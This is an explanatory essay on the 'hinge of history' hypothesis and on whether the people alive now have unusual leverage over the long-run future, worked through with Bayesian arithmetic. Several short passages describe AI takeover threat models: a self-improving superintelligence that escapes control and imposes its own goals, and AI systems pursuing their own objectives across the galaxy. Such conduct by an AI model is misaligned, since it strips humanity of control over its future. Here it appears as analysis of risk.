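# An eventful era versus an era of high leverage for the people living in it

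## The claim that the present is the most influential time

The hinge of history hypothesis is the claim that people living now have more influence over the long-run future than nearly anyone else who will ever live. The name comes from the British philosopher Derek Parfit. He wrote in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that "the next few centuries will be the most important in human history", and in the second volume of *On What Matters* (2011) he wrote, "We live during the hinge of history". He argued that the world had never changed as fast as in the last two centuries, and that people would soon have the power to transform themselves and their successors as well as their surroundings. If they acted wisely for the next few centuries, he thought, humanity would get through "its most dangerous and decisive period", and its descendants could spread through the galaxy.

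Parfit's books assert the claim only in passing and do not argue for it, as the Oxford philosopher William MacAskill notes in *Are We Living at the Hinge of History?* (2020). Parfit came closest to arguing for it in a talk in Oxford in 2015. Humans may well be the only intelligent beings in the observable universe, he said, so if they destroy themselves, nobody else will found the galaxy-wide civilisation that they might have founded. A species confined to one planet can lose everything to one large asteroid. The danger falls once people have settled elsewhere, so the years before then are the critical ones. Others have since taken up the idea, mostly in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. The EA Forum's *Hinge of history* entry lists the philosopher Toby Ord and the grant-maker Holden Karnofsky among those who have endorsed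 it.

Most people in this debate are longtermists. *Essays on Longtermism* (Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad, 2025) roughly defines longtermism as the view that making the long-term future go better is a key moral priority of the present. Longtermists usually argue that an astronomical number of people could live in the future, and that what happens to them matters just as much even though it happens later (Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley, *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*).

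Longtermism does not imply the hinge hypothesis, though people often hold both views. In *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, MacAskill (2019) had the impression that many longtermists he knew gave more than a 30% chance to this century being the most influential ever. He found the combination odd. Someone can care a great deal about the far future and still think that the moments that matter most for it are yet to come.

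That possibility bears on whether a longtermist should act now or save. By MacAskill's arithmetic, money that earns 5% a year after inflation grows about 17,000-fold in 200 years. If its return beats the growth of the world economy by one percentage point, its share of that economy grows sevenfold over the same period. A delay of two centuries loses very little when the future might last billions of years. So a donor with no special attachment to her own century has a good reason to invest, and to hand the proceeds to younger people who share her values and will do the same. MacAskill also counts time spent increasing the number of impartial altruists as investment, since that too builds up resources for later use.

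The case for saving weakens if today's opportunities are unusually good. Suppose the best thing a donor can do now with a given sum is worth 1 unit of value. If some future person has a 50% chance of finding an option worth 2, and otherwise has one worth 0.5, the sum is worth 1.25 on average if the donor passes it on, so she should. If the chance of the better option is only 10%, the average drops to 0.65, and she should spend the money herself. She needs to compare the expected good that a unit of resources does when people spend it directly at different times. MacAskill calls this quantity "influentialness"; leverage is a shorter name for it.

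Parfit's "next few centuries" is too broad a period for someone deciding whether to spend now or save. If the best moment is a hundred or a thousand years away, she should save. She has a reason to spend at once only if leverage is far higher in her own lifetime than afterwards, so MacAskill tests that bolder claim. He does not think the argument for saving implies that every generation should save for ever. Growth in knowledge will eventually slow down, each generation that waits has less future left to improve, and at some point the loss from delay outweighs the gain.

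The philosopher Peter Singer is wary of basing priorities on whether the present is the most influential time. In *The Hinge of History*, Singer (2021) grants that people now could be making choices that determine whether billions of stars are ever populated. But he worries that present problems seem almost trivial compared with extinction, and that this comparison can be used to excuse nearly anything. He would rather reduce the risk of extinction in ways that also help people alive today. He suggests that lifting people out of poverty and educating them is about as likely as almost anything else to improve the future if this is the most influential time, and worth doing if it is not. Singer gives no estimate to support the claim that this work is about as likely to help as the alternatives, and that is a lot to assume. If leverage can differ enormously between centuries, it probably also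 differs a good deal between projects.

### Two routes to the hinge

One argument for the hypothesis starts from the risk of extinction. In *Pale Blue Dot* (1994), the astronomer Carl Sagan imagined many worlds on which a species discovers science and soon makes devices that could destroy it. Some civilisations limit what anyone may do and "safely pass through the time of perils"; others perish. On this view, humanity entered its own time of perils with nuclear weapons, and engineered pathogens will add to the danger. It also holds that the risk will fall within a few centuries, because by then people will either be wise enough to manage their technology or live on several planets.

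The argument depends on the danger being temporary. If the risk of extinction will be higher in some later century, that century may be the better time to act. If the risk stays high indefinitely, humanity cannot expect to last long whatever anyone does now. At a constant risk of 10% a century, it can expect to last about ten centuries. Surviving this century is then much less valuable, because a vast future is unlikely to follow.

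Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, published a version of the idea in January 2026 in *The Adolescence of Technology*. The essay starts from the film of Sagan's novel *Contact*, whose heroine would ask an alien civilisation how it survived its "technological adolescence" without destroying itself. Amodei writes that AI is about to give humanity almost unimaginable power, and that it is unclear whether social and political systems are mature enough to wield it. He also believes that the odds are good if people act decisively and carefully. The danger alone does not establish this further claim about what action can achieve.

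The other argument for the hypothesis concerns control over the future. Its best-known advocates, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, expect AI that surpasses human intelligence to let whoever is in charge when this happens lock in their values permanently. The mechanism is a feedback loop. Engineers build a system that can improve its own intelligence, each improvement makes it better at finding the next, and after enough rounds, perhaps within days or weeks, it is more intelligent than all of humanity combined. It could then control the fate of the human species and every resource within reach in space. If its makers failed to align it with human values, its own goals would determine the rest of history. Otherwise, the preferences of whoever controls it would, whether that is everyone or a small group. MacAskill's 2019 post credits the researcher Carl Shulman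 with a more general version, in which the decisive moment comes when people learn to engineer the motivations of the next generation, through AI or something like genetic engineering.

In practice, the extinction view and the lock-in view both depend on AI. Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) put the chance of an existential catastrophe this century, meaning extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential, at about one in six. Misaligned superintelligence accounted for almost two-thirds of that risk. If estimates like these are right, the claim that we live in a time of perils is mainly a claim about AI, and Parfit's remedy of settling other planets would do little to reduce the danger. MacAskill observes that a hostile superintelligence would not find it much harder to kill everyone in two planetary systems than in one.

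### Why MacAskill doubted it

MacAskill's reply begins with a prior, the probability a person gives a claim before considering the evidence. Her posterior is the probability she gives it afterwards. In *The hinge of history hypothesis*, Mogensen (2022) illustrates a prior with a party whose host secretly admires 4 of the 20 guests. A guest who knows only this should have a prior of 20% that she is one of them. We can extend the example by adding evidence. The host crosses the room to talk to her, and she knows that he does this with all 4 guests he admires and 4 of the other 16. He admires half of the 8 guests he approaches, so her posterior is 50%.

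The guests stand for everyone who will ever live. If humanity survives and spreads to other stars, trillions upon trillions of people are still to come, and very few of them can be among the most influential. Someone who knows only that she is one of all these people should think her chance of being among those few is comparable to winning a lottery, even on modest assumptions about the population. Evidence can raise that chance, as the host's visit did. But MacAskill judged that the arguments for the time of perils and for lock-in, which were informal and concerned events that had not yet happened, were far weaker than required.

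MacAskill was also suspicious of the sense that the present is uniquely important, because people see the importance of events around them much more easily than that of events in other centuries, and they have announced decisive moments before. Li Si, a philosopher of the Qin dynasty, urged his ruler to conquer the rival Chinese states because this was "the one moment in 10,000 ages". Qin did go on to unify China, which was a major event but hardly the most important in ten thousand ages. MacAskill thinks an argument that puts the person making it at the centre of history is more likely to contain a mistake than to reach a true conclusion.

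MacAskill still thought the present was unusual. The world economy grows by about 3.5% a year, and even 2% growth could not last, because after 10,000 years output would be 10<sup>19</sup> times today's world total for every atom in the galaxy. Fast growth must therefore be limited to a brief stretch of history. New technologies arrive quickly during that stretch, so any technology that determines how the future goes is more likely to arrive then. MacAskill considered this the best argument for the hinge hypothesis. Its weakness is that the stretch could include several centuries after this one, and a hinge somewhere in the next few hundred years is not a reason for the donor to spend now.

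Mogensen objects that MacAskill's claim differs from Parfit's. Parfit's hinge is a time when humanity's survival is in doubt, which is why his 2011 sentence begins with "if". MacAskill's version assumes an astronomically large future population, so anyone who knew it was true would know that humanity would survive, and would see no urgency in reducing the risk of extinction. If survival is uncertain, the prior is not so tiny, because in futures that end early, the people alive now make up a large share of everyone who lives from now on. MacAskill had said that he was not interpreting Parfit, which is fair, but the objection still counts against using MacAskill's result to dismiss what Parfit and Ord believe.

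### Transformative AI and timelines

MacAskill has since changed his mind, at least in part. In a 2025 interview with the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, he contrasted expecting broad historical trends to continue, which his sceptical case had relied on, with reasoning in detail about the mechanisms behind them. By his informal reckoning, detailed reasoning had since led to better predictions about the early spread of Covid, solar power and progress in AI. He acknowledged that superforecasters, people with unusually good records of prediction, did not share many of his new views.

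His new view depends heavily on how soon we get transformative AI, meaning AI that changes civilisation at least as much as the industrial revolution did. This definition is based on effects, whereas people in the industry more often define their target by ability. Amodei's "powerful AI", for instance, is a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can work alone on a task for days or weeks, and can run as millions of copies at ten to a hundred times human speed. Such a model would very probably be transformative, but its effects might come some years later, because clinical trials, regulation and construction take time.

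A person's timelines are the probabilities she assigns to different possible arrival dates for transformative AI. For example, she might give a 25% chance that it arrives by 2029, 60% that it arrives by 2035, and 10% that it doesn't arrive this century. People with "short timelines" put much of their probability on the next few years. Amodei wrote that powerful AI could be one or two years away or considerably further off, and thought there was a very strong chance of it within a few years. MacAskill took seriously the possibility of human-level AI within three to five years.

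In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) consider what would follow if AI drove a century of technological progress in a decade. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, MacAskill imagined the past century happening at that speed: three months would separate the start of the Manhattan Project from the bombing of Hiroshima, and the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted a little over a day. Such an era would be eventful, but the example is discouraging for anyone hoping to steer it, because human deliberation would not speed up to match. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real crisis, thought that if the participants had had 24 hours instead of 13 days, they would probably have taken much riskier actions.

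Showing that people can alter the outcome requires a separate argument. MacAskill argues that if extinction risk were high but nobody could reduce it, the time of perils would be "of historical interest" but wouldn't help anyone decide what to do. His 2019 post describes a less obvious case, in which people live at a transformative moment they could in principle affect, but predict the results of their actions so badly, or know so little about which values are right, that they would do better to save their resources for wiser successors.

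MacAskill and Moorhouse think that people can usefully act now. Their proposals include spreading data centres and the semiconductor supply chain across democratic countries, and building AI tools for collective decision-making before the fastest changes begin. Each proposal depends on the claim that it would make a particular outcome more likely, and a forecast of AI's arrival doesn't establish this. Transformative AI may well be coming soon, but that alone doesn't show that people now alive can change how it goes.

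## When much is decided and when people can change what is decided

People who call the present the most important time in history may mean any of three things. A time is eventful if a great deal changes during it, or if some large question gets a lasting answer, whether or not anyone could have altered that answer. It is pivotal if some available action would greatly change the long-run future, even if nobody can know this. It has high leverage if people, given what they actually know, can do an unusual amount of expected good with each unit of resources they spend directly.

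Suppose a dam above a town is about to burst. The night will be eventful whatever anyone does. It is also pivotal if opening a certain valve would save the dam, even if nobody knows the valve exists. A person has leverage only if she can reach the valve and has some reason to believe that opening it will help. Even an excellent forecast that the dam will burst at midnight is not evidence that there is a valve.

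### MacAskill's definition

In *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, MacAskill first defined leverage, or "influentialness", by asking readers when they would prefer to give an extra unit of resources to an altruist who cares about the long-run future and must spend it on direct work rather than invest it. One time is more influential than another if readers would rather give the unit to an altruist living at that time. To compare distant centuries, he needed a unit that made sense in all of them, so he chose a megajoule of stored, usable energy, which could be grain in the past, oil today and antimatter in the future.

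He admitted that he was "bundling two different ideas" into one term: how pivotal a moment is, and how much people can do about it. The combined term suits a donor, who only wants to know how much good her money will do. But it means leverage can be low for two different reasons. There may be no available action that would change the outcome, in which case learning more won't help. Or such an action may exist but nobody can identify it, and then finding out more may be the most useful thing to do.

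### Total influence and influence per person

Leverage is how much one person or one unit of resources can do, and it may fall while the total influence of everyone alive rises. MacAskill thought the 20th century could have been "a bigger deal" than the 17th, but that an altruist might still have had more direct impact in the 17th, when there were only a fifth as many people.

As an invented example, suppose that people in the 17th century changed the value of the long-run future by 100 units in total, and people in the 20th century changed it by 300. If the population grew from 1 unit to 5 and everyone within each century had an equal share of the influence, then influence per person fell from 100 to 60 even though the total tripled. The total would have had to grow more than fivefold for the average person to gain. Influence per unit of resources fell further, because people also became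 richer. If each person in the 20th century had ten times the resources of someone in the 17th, it fell from 100 to 6.

One reader of MacAskill's post pointed out that a small population does not by itself give each person more leverage. If every generation were a tenth of its actual size, each person would control a larger share of the world's resources but could affect only a tenth as many people, and the two effects would roughly cancel. The 17th century's smaller population gave its people more leverage only because the same enormous future lay ahead of both centuries.

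MacAskill asked readers to vote on a better name than "hingeyness", and "pivotality" came first with 17 votes. In the discussion below the post, Carl Shulman said he thought all the candidates would mislead, because none of them conveyed that the quantity was per person or per unit of resources. He thought people would hear "this is the century when things will be decided", when the intended meaning was that marginal influence is highest this century, largely because almost nobody has tried to use it or will try.

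The two can come apart because of crowding. In his later chapter, MacAskill borrows a model from the economist Philip Trammell, in which the good that philanthropists do at a given time depends on how much they spend, how quickly the returns diminish, and a scale factor for the opportunities available. MacAskill identifies influentialness with the scale factor. As an illustration, let the good they do equal the scale factor times the square root of total spending. In a quiet decade the scale factor is 10 and other people already spend 1 unit. In a decisive decade it is 20 and other people already spend 100. One more unit then does this much good:

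- in the quiet decade, 10 × (√2 − √1), or about 4.1
- in the decisive decade, 20 × (√101 − √100), or about 1.0

Philanthropy achieves far more in total in the decisive decade, but an extra unit of giving achieves about four times as much in the quiet one. The two periods can therefore rank in opposite orders under MacAskill's scale factor and Shulman's marginal influence. In the discussion, MacAskill listed the level of existing spending on the long-term future among the things that reduce a period's influence, which fits Shulman's reading better. A donor with one unit to give should compare the periods by marginal influence.

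Shulman found it quite plausible that one more altruist could have done much more to reduce long-run risks in 1960 than in 2019, because she could have helped found fields that had few people in them. He argued that founding a field such as AI safety does much more per person than enlarging it by 1% later. In a world where everyone already had the right values and knew how to act on them, extra altruistic money would be "gilding the lily", even if that world faced momentous decisions.

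### Risks, chances and who can act on them

A very large asteroid impact would be about as eventful as anything that could happen to humanity. MacAskill observes that in 1600 nobody knew of this danger, and nobody could have done anything about it if they had. An impact then would have made the era eventful but not pivotal. Astronomers have since found all the near-Earth asteroids more than 10 km across and over 95% of those larger than 1 km. There are also several ways to deflect one, so people could now act on a warning. But MacAskill puts the chance of a collision at only about one in a hundred million a year even if nobody intervenes, so there is little risk to remove.

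The size of a risk is a poor guide to leverage in general. Imagine that a billion dollars could cut a 20% risk of extinction to 19.99%, or a 2% risk to 1.5%. A time with the 20% risk is more eventful, but the money would reduce the 2% risk by fifty times as much. In 2019 MacAskill therefore added that the time-of-perils view requires that efforts to reduce the risk be unusually cost-effective, perhaps because few people are making them.

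Ignorance can also remove leverage. MacAskill imagines a hunter-gatherer who could have shaped the entire future of the human race but had no way of knowing it. She lived at a pivotal time but had no unusual leverage, because she could not turn resources into large amounts of expected value.

In a comment on the 2019 post, Max Daniel suggested a less fanciful case. In prehistory, a group of only about 70 people may have settled North America, and the world's population may at some point have fallen to about 2,000. Daniel wasn't sure that numbers had ever been so low. If they were, one person's actions might have determined whether the group survived, on a day that seemed ordinary to her. Daniel added that the best thing she could have done was probably to help hunt a bison, which she would have done anyway. An altruist in her place who was concerned with the far future would therefore have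 changed almost nothing.

A definition that ignores knowledge leads to odd results. Bob Jacobs's *A toy model of hingeyness* (2020) represents history as a branching tree of decisions. A commenter objected to defining a decision's importance by the total range of outcomes it leaves possible. Each choice closes off some branches and never reopens any, so older decisions would automatically count as more important. Jacobs revised the post in response. Someone also suggested in the comments that each branch might need a probability or a cost, which would be a step from measuring how pivotal a moment is towards measuring leverage.

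Leverage depends on what people can do, whether or not they do it. MacAskill imagines someone in 1910 who knew what Hitler would go on to do and had the chance to discourage him from entering politics, but chose not to. By his definition this person was highly influential, although she didn't change the course of history. Hitler's real acquaintances in 1910 may have had the same chance without knowing what he would do. If discouraging him would have worked, the year was pivotal, but they had no special leverage because they lacked that knowledge. A historian who looked only for people who changed things would overlook people in either position.

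Access to opportunities also differs between people alive at the same time. Even if this is the most influential time ever, a farmer in the Central African Republic cannot take the opportunities that make it so. MacAskill therefore assigns influence to a person at a time, not just to a time. The same model can then help a donor decide who should spend her money as well as when.

People living at the same time differ greatly in influence, which complicates any claim about a whole period. Daniel wondered whether such a claim should refer to a person picked at random, the person with median influence or the person with the most. Someone who can launch a nuclear weapon has far more influence than a poor farmer in rural China or India, and such a farmer may not have much influence even if Bostrom and Yudkowsky are right about AI. The claim that people living now have exceptional leverage could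 be true of a few thousand people in governments and AI companies, and of those who can fund or persuade them, and false of almost everyone else.

### What Karnofsky means by the "most important century"

Holden Karnofsky argues in his blog series *The Most Important Century* (2021) that advanced AI could make this century the most important one ever for humanity. In *Some additional detail on what I mean by "most important century"*, he distinguishes two meanings of the phrase.

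On the more modest meaning, this is the most important century for humans, because humans as we know them will stop being the main force in world events. Civilisation might end, digital people (minds that run on computers) might come to outnumber and outpace everyone else, or AI systems might spread across the galaxy pursuing their own objectives. On the more ambitious meaning, which he thought half as likely, this is the most important century for all intelligent life in the galaxy. Whatever takes over from humans would build very stable civilisations whose values would be locked in for billions of years.

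The ambitious meaning is about how much is settled this century and for how long, so it is a claim that the century is eventful. The modest one also involves leverage. Karnofsky calls this century "the best opportunity humans will have" to influence the future, and the series describes it as "our last chance to shape how that transition happens". Both phrases compare this century with later ones. If they are right, people have a reason not to save resources for a later century. They could still be right if nobody can do much now, because even the best or last opportunity may be a poor one.

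One of Karnofsky's examples shows how easy it is to confuse an eventful era with one of high leverage. He suggests that the most important century for chimpanzees may have been a past one in which humans started to emerge. That century may have been very eventful for chimpanzees, but they could not have done anything about it. On his summary page, *Most important century*, he argues that we live in an extraordinary era even if expansion through the galaxy starts 100,000 years from now, because we are among the first of a staggering number of people. But we could be this early and still have no say in what follows.

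Elsewhere in the series, Karnofsky explains that he means both that significant events will occur this century and that people living in it have the chance to affect huge numbers of people to come, if they can make enough sense of the situation to find helpful actions. A pivotal time has high leverage only if people can meet that condition. He gives one reason to think it is easier to meet now than it used to be. In a footnote, he grants that actions in past centuries also affected the future, but says their effects were highly chaotic and unpredictable compared with those of actions taken close to the transition. Even if he is right, it remains open whether people today can predict the effects of their actions well enough.

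His practical advice allows for that doubt. In *Call to vigilance* (2021), Karnofsky asks readers not to rush to "do something" and then move on. He advises them to take whatever robustly good actions they can, and otherwise to put themselves in a better position to take important actions when the time comes. Much of this is preparation rather than immediate action. Someone can believe that this century is extraordinarily eventful and still think she has little leverage this year.

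Arjun Khemani criticized the phrase in *Why this isn't the "most important century"* (2022), a post that the EA Forum lists under the hinge of history. Khemani argued that a few powerful new technologies don't make a century the most important of all time, because every century since the Enlightenment has been the most important so far and later ones may bring something more significant still. This objection is about how eventful the century is, and it identifies a real gap in Karnofsky's argument. Karnofsky needs lock-in to rule out the later centuries, and powerful technology could arrive without it.

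Khemani also asked whether people in every century have had the chance to affect huge numbers of future people. They have, in the sense that makes a time pivotal. But if Karnofsky's footnote is right, people in most centuries could not have known which of their actions would help, so they had little leverage.

### Whose beliefs count

MacAskill defines leverage in terms of expected good, which depends on probabilities, but Mogensen points out that he is unclear about whose probabilities to use. MacAskill argues that well-educated Europeans in 1600 had less influence than people today partly because they knew so little. They believed that witches could summon storms and that mice arose spontaneously in piles of straw. But he also says that the probabilities in his definition are "our own". By our probabilities, ignorance did not limit how much good those Europeans could do. We know that infection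 with cowpox protects people against smallpox, so infecting people deliberately would have had enormous expected value in 1600, almost two centuries before Edward Jenner tried it.

Moral error creates the same difficulty. MacAskill thinks moral progress is the most important reason people today have more influence, since people in 1600 regarded slavery as natural and celebrated torture. Mogensen replies that mistaken values make a person less likely to choose actions that do good, but don't reduce how much good she could do. MacAskill's own example of Hitler's acquaintance depends on this distinction.

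Mogensen considers a repair that he credits to an anonymous referee and Ben Eggleston. We use the 1600 person's own factual and moral beliefs to work out what she would have chosen if she had tried to do as much good as possible, and then use our beliefs to judge how much good that choice would have done in expectation.

Suppose she could have paid for a trial of cowpox, which we value at 100 units, or endowed a monastery, which we value at 2. Given what she believed, we think there is a 3% chance that she would have picked the trial. Her leverage is therefore 0.03 × 100 + 0.97 × 2, or about 5. The most she could have done is worth 100, and what she actually did may have been worth nothing. If her moral beliefs would have led her to pay for the persecution of heretics, her leverage could be negative.

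MacAskill already reasons in much this way about people in the future. Suppose you have a 60% chance of making the right decision about a sum of money, someone later will have an 80% chance, and the right decision is worth 1 unit and the wrong one nothing. You should be willing to give up as much as 0.2 units to pass the money on. The 80% is your own estimate of how well that person will choose, so the calculation uses both your probabilities and their beliefs, as the repaired definition does.

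One difficulty is that a person in 1600 who wanted to do the most good might have decided to invest, so we have to imagine her wanting to do the most good through direct spending. That is a peculiar aim, though Mogensen doesn't think this is obviously fatal. We also have to decide what else to change about her. Shulman noted in the discussion of the 2019 post that no community of longtermist altruists existed in earlier periods, so anyone assessing those periods has to imagine one, and the answer depends on what they imagine.

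MacAskill doubted that someone in 1600 could have known that contributing to science was a good way to influence the long-run future. Shulman answered that only a small group holds longtermist views today, much as only a small group supported Francis Bacon's scientific programme then. An unusually well-informed reformer of 1600 may therefore be a fairer comparison for today's longtermists than a typical educated European. The choice could matter a lot, because some people in 1600 were much closer to today's knowledge than others.

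How a period ranks by leverage also depends on the values of whoever makes the comparison. MacAskill accepts that Victorians might have preferred acting on their own values, even with a very poor understanding of how to promote them, to passing their money to better-informed successors who wanted something else. We would rather they had passed it on. People who expect later generations to have better values will be more willing to wait.

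### Where direct spending ends

Mogensen thinks the deepest problems concern the line between direct spending and investment. MacAskill counts time spent recruiting altruists as investment. But when he argues that people in 1600 had few good opportunities, he allows that shaping lasting values, for instance through religious institutions, may be an exception, which suggests that he counts this as direct spending. The two positions don't strictly contradict each other, because people can improve values without creating impartial altruists, for example by persuading others that judicial torture is wrong. But Mogensen wonders why anyone would want to draw the line there. He also asks how MacAskill would classify money, as opposed to time, spent on recruiting altruists, and efforts to give existing altruists more power.

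Earlier people shaped the opportunities, abilities and goals of everyone who came after them, so the claim that they had less influence is surprising. MacAskill can make it because his definition of influence excludes whatever they could achieve by investing. He accepts that if investments reliably grow, an earlier generation can always do more good by passing a larger sum to a later, more influential one. The more activities count as investment, the easier it is to conclude that people in the past had little influence.

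Mogensen shows that longtermists cannot use a natural definition on which investment aims at benefits in the distant future and direct spending aims at benefits soon. They think the effects that matter most lie in the far future, so this definition would count nearly everything they consider worth doing as investment. They would then have no choice to make between spending and investing, and opportunities to shape the long-run future would add nothing to a period's influence.

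The comments on the 2019 post suggest a more workable test. One reader called the reduction of extinction risk "the mother of all punting strategies", because it leaves decisions to future generations. Another replied that preventing extinction affects all future generations directly, and that most of its effects do not depend on the people who live at the most influential times. On this view, an activity is an investment to the extent that its benefits depend on later people making good use of what they receive. A savings fund and a recruitment drive are clearly investments, while stopping a pandemic that would have killed everyone is mostly direct spending.

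Many projects are part object-level action and part investment. Shulman's altruist of 1960 would have reduced risk by helping to build new fields of research, which he described as object-level action. But he also remarked that established fields attract resources that can go towards future problems, and so look like investments. How much leverage she had in 1960 depends on how we divide the benefits of her work between the two.

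The EA Forum writer OscarD, reviewing the debate in *We should act as if we live at the hinge of history* (2025), agrees with Mogensen that MacAskill's treatment of investment needs refining. OscarD still thinks some version of MacAskill's claim that influence has grown over time is probably true, but only for very broad comparisons, such as between agricultural and industrial societies. There is little reason to think that people had more influence in the year 700 than in 600. This seems about right. Differences in knowledge and technology between distant eras remain large under many ways of dividing history, but a comparison between 1960 and the present could easily go either way.

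Mogensen's objections matter less for the decisions that people face today. A donor choosing between a project and a savings fund can use her own probabilities for what each would achieve, including her estimate of how wisely later people would spend the fund. She does not need to know what anyone in 1600 would have done, or to have a general theory of investment. The objections also do not remove the difference between an eventful time and one with high leverage. However she classifies the project, she still has to estimate how much it would change the outcome, and she cannot infer that from how much is at stake.

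## What signs of approaching transformative AI do and do not show

Someone who watches AI systems improve month after month has good reason to become more confident that transformative AI is close. She may also come to believe that her choices matter more than those of almost anyone who will ever live. Probability theory shows how strongly evidence for the first belief can support the second.

The transition is the period in which transformative AI arrives and has its main effects on the world. Let T be the claim that the transition comes soon. Let L be the claim that people alive now have exceptional leverage, meaning that the resources they spend directly do an unusual amount of expected good. Let E be some evidence of AI progress, such as a record score on a test of ability. P(L|T) is the probability of L if T is true.

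### A ceiling on what forecasts can establish

Suppose that E bears on L only through T. In other words, if we already knew whether the transition was coming soon, the test score would give us no further reason to change our minds about leverage. Then:

P(L|E) = P(L|T) × P(T|E) + P(L|not T) × P(not T|E)

The right-hand side is a weighted average of P(L|T) and P(L|not T). Evidence of AI progress changes the weights but not those two probabilities. Most people in this debate think exceptional leverage is more likely if the transition is near. On that view, P(L|T) is the larger of the two, so P(L|E) cannot exceed it, however strong the evidence for T becomes.

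As an invented example, let P(L|T) be 0.2 and P(L|not T) be 0.01. The probability of L then depends on the probability of T as follows:

- if P(T) is 0.1, P(L) is 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.01 × 0.9, or 0.029
- if P(T) is 0.9, P(L) is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.01 × 0.1, or 0.181
- if T is certain, P(L) is 0.2

When a person's probability that transformative AI is approaching (T) rises from 0.1 to 0.9, her probability that people living now have high leverage (L) rises about sixfold, to 0.181. She still thinks L is probably false, and becoming certain of T would add only another 0.019. If she instead learned something about what people can do that doubled P(L|T) to 0.4, P(L) would rise to 0.361.

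We can also put this in terms of Bayes factors. The Bayes factor of evidence for a hypothesis is how many times more likely the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Multiplying the prior odds by it gives the posterior odds. Raising the probability of T from 0.1 to 0.9 changes its odds from 1:9 to 9:1, which requires a Bayes factor of 81. The same evidence has a Bayes factor of only about 7.4 for L, and even proof of T would have one of at most about 8.4.

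Evidence that transformative AI is approaching can also affect leverage in other ways. MacAskill points out that long-term plans are easier to make and fund in a stable world, where altruists who care about the long run have an advantage because most people neglect anything that pays off late. They lose this advantage in a period of rapid change, when such plans depend on technologies that nobody can predict. Very fast progress in AI could therefore raise the probability of transformative AI, P(T), while lowering the probability of high leverage given transformative AI, P(L|T).

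Other evidence might raise P(L|T). Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, report that 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022. This could be evidence about whose decisions matter, even if we already knew when the transition would come. It is useful to ask of any AI news whether it would still change our view of what people can do if we already knew that date, and most benchmark scores wouldn't.

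### How much evidence a tiny prior demands

MacAskill's doubts about the hinge hypothesis began with a very low prior. If a hundred trillion people are still to come, the chance that a given person is among the million most influential is 1 in 100 million. MacAskill calculates that raising this to 1 in 10 would take a Bayes factor of about 10 million. A randomised controlled trial that just reaches the usual threshold for statistical significance has a Bayes factor of about 3, and a factor of 100 counts as "decisive" evidence.

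*Are we living at the most influential time in history?* makes a rough estimate of how strongly the available evidence supports the claim that we are. It assumes that people at the hinge of history would certainly have what looked like good evidence of it, and asks how often other people would too. It supposes that this happened in just one century of the past 10,000 years, though it acknowledges many candidates, including the birth of Christianity, the Reformation and the two world wars. That gives a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100, and so a Bayes factor of at most 100.

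In that post he compared centuries and started from a prior of 1 in 100,000, so a factor of 100 raised it to 1 in 1,000. The same factor would raise a prior of 1 in 100 million to only 1 in a million.

Progress in AI can show that the transition is near, but people now alive would see exactly the same progress if they could do little about it. A factor of 100 may seem too low for this evidence, since no earlier century had machines that could prove theorems or write software, so nobody then could have raised this particular false alarm. But a larger factor would only help rule out the possibility that T is false. In the invented example, the probability before any evidence is 0.02 that T and L are both true and 0.08 that T is true and L is false, so the odds against L are still 4 to 1 even if T is certain.

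People have a poor record of judging which technologies matter. MacAskill notes that many were once alarmed by trains and bicycles. A commenter on his post gave examples of the opposite mistake. Lucretius and, some 1,800 years later, Isaac Newton both noticed rapid invention around them but explained it away by saying that humanity was young and still catching up. Newton died a few decades before the industrial revolution. MacAskill replied, correctly, that such misses do not justify a high posterior. Besides, Newton misjudged how eventful his era was, and a correct forecast would not have told him what to do about it.

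### Two priors that do not fit together

Evidence about AI could close a gap as large as MacAskill's only if the transition was itself very improbable beforehand. L is at least as probable as L and T together, so P(L) is at least P(L|T) × P(T). It follows that:

P(L|T) ≤ P(L) / P(T)

Let L be the claim that people living now have unusually high leverage, and T the claim that they are living through a transition to transformative AI. Suppose that, before any evidence, P(L) is 1 in 100 million and P(T) is also small, say 5 in 100 million. Then P(L|T) can be as high as 0.2, and strong enough evidence of AI progress could raise P(T) to 0.9 and P(L) to about 0.18. That evidence would remove most of the initial improbability of L, leaving only ordinary uncertainty about whether people can do much about a transition they are living through.

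If the prior P(T) was 1 in 10, P(L|T) can be at most 1 in 10 million. Someone who started with these priors and then became certain that AI would transform the world next year should consider L at most ten times as likely as before, which is still negligible. She cannot consistently hold a tiny prior for L, an ordinary prior for T and a high P(L|T).

MacAskill makes a related argument about superintelligence. On Bostrom and Yudkowsky's view, its creation decides the rest of history, and people alive at the time can affect how. P(L|T) is then close to 1, so if P(L) is tiny, P(T) must be too. He concludes that anyone who finds it hard to believe that they are among the most influential people ever must reject this view. But they could reject only the claim about influence and keep the forecast of superintelligence. That option becomes more attractive as the evidence of AI progress gets stronger.

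In the discussion of *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, Toby Ord argued that a decisive event this century was not especially unlikely. He used Laplace's rule of succession. Under this rule, if something hasn't happened in n periods, the chance that it happens in the next one is 1/(n + 2). Our species has existed for about 2,000 centuries, so the chance for this century is roughly 1 in 2,000. Ord preferred to measure history in lives rather than centuries. About a twentieth of everyone who has ever lived is alive now, which raised his estimate to about 5%.

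MacAskill replied that Ord's prior was for an event such as lock-in happening this century, while his own was for being among the most influential people ever. He wrote that perhaps a lock-in is likely, but people now can't do anything about it and people in the future could. Ord accepted that a century's influence depends on whether anyone can affect the event. But he thought most people would agree that if humanity were going to end next century, it would not be surprising for this century or the next to be the most influential. He also objected that MacAskill's way of setting priors "proves too much", because it leaves almost no chance of extinction or permanent lock-in in the next century.

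If we combine Ord's 5% with MacAskill's 1 in 100 million, P(L|T) is at most 1 in 5 million. That is an extremely confident conclusion about politics and engineering to draw from counting people. A better explanation is that the two priors suit people who know different things. Ord's is for someone who knows that about 2,000 centuries of human history have passed without a decisive event, while MacAskill's is for someone who has no idea when she lives.

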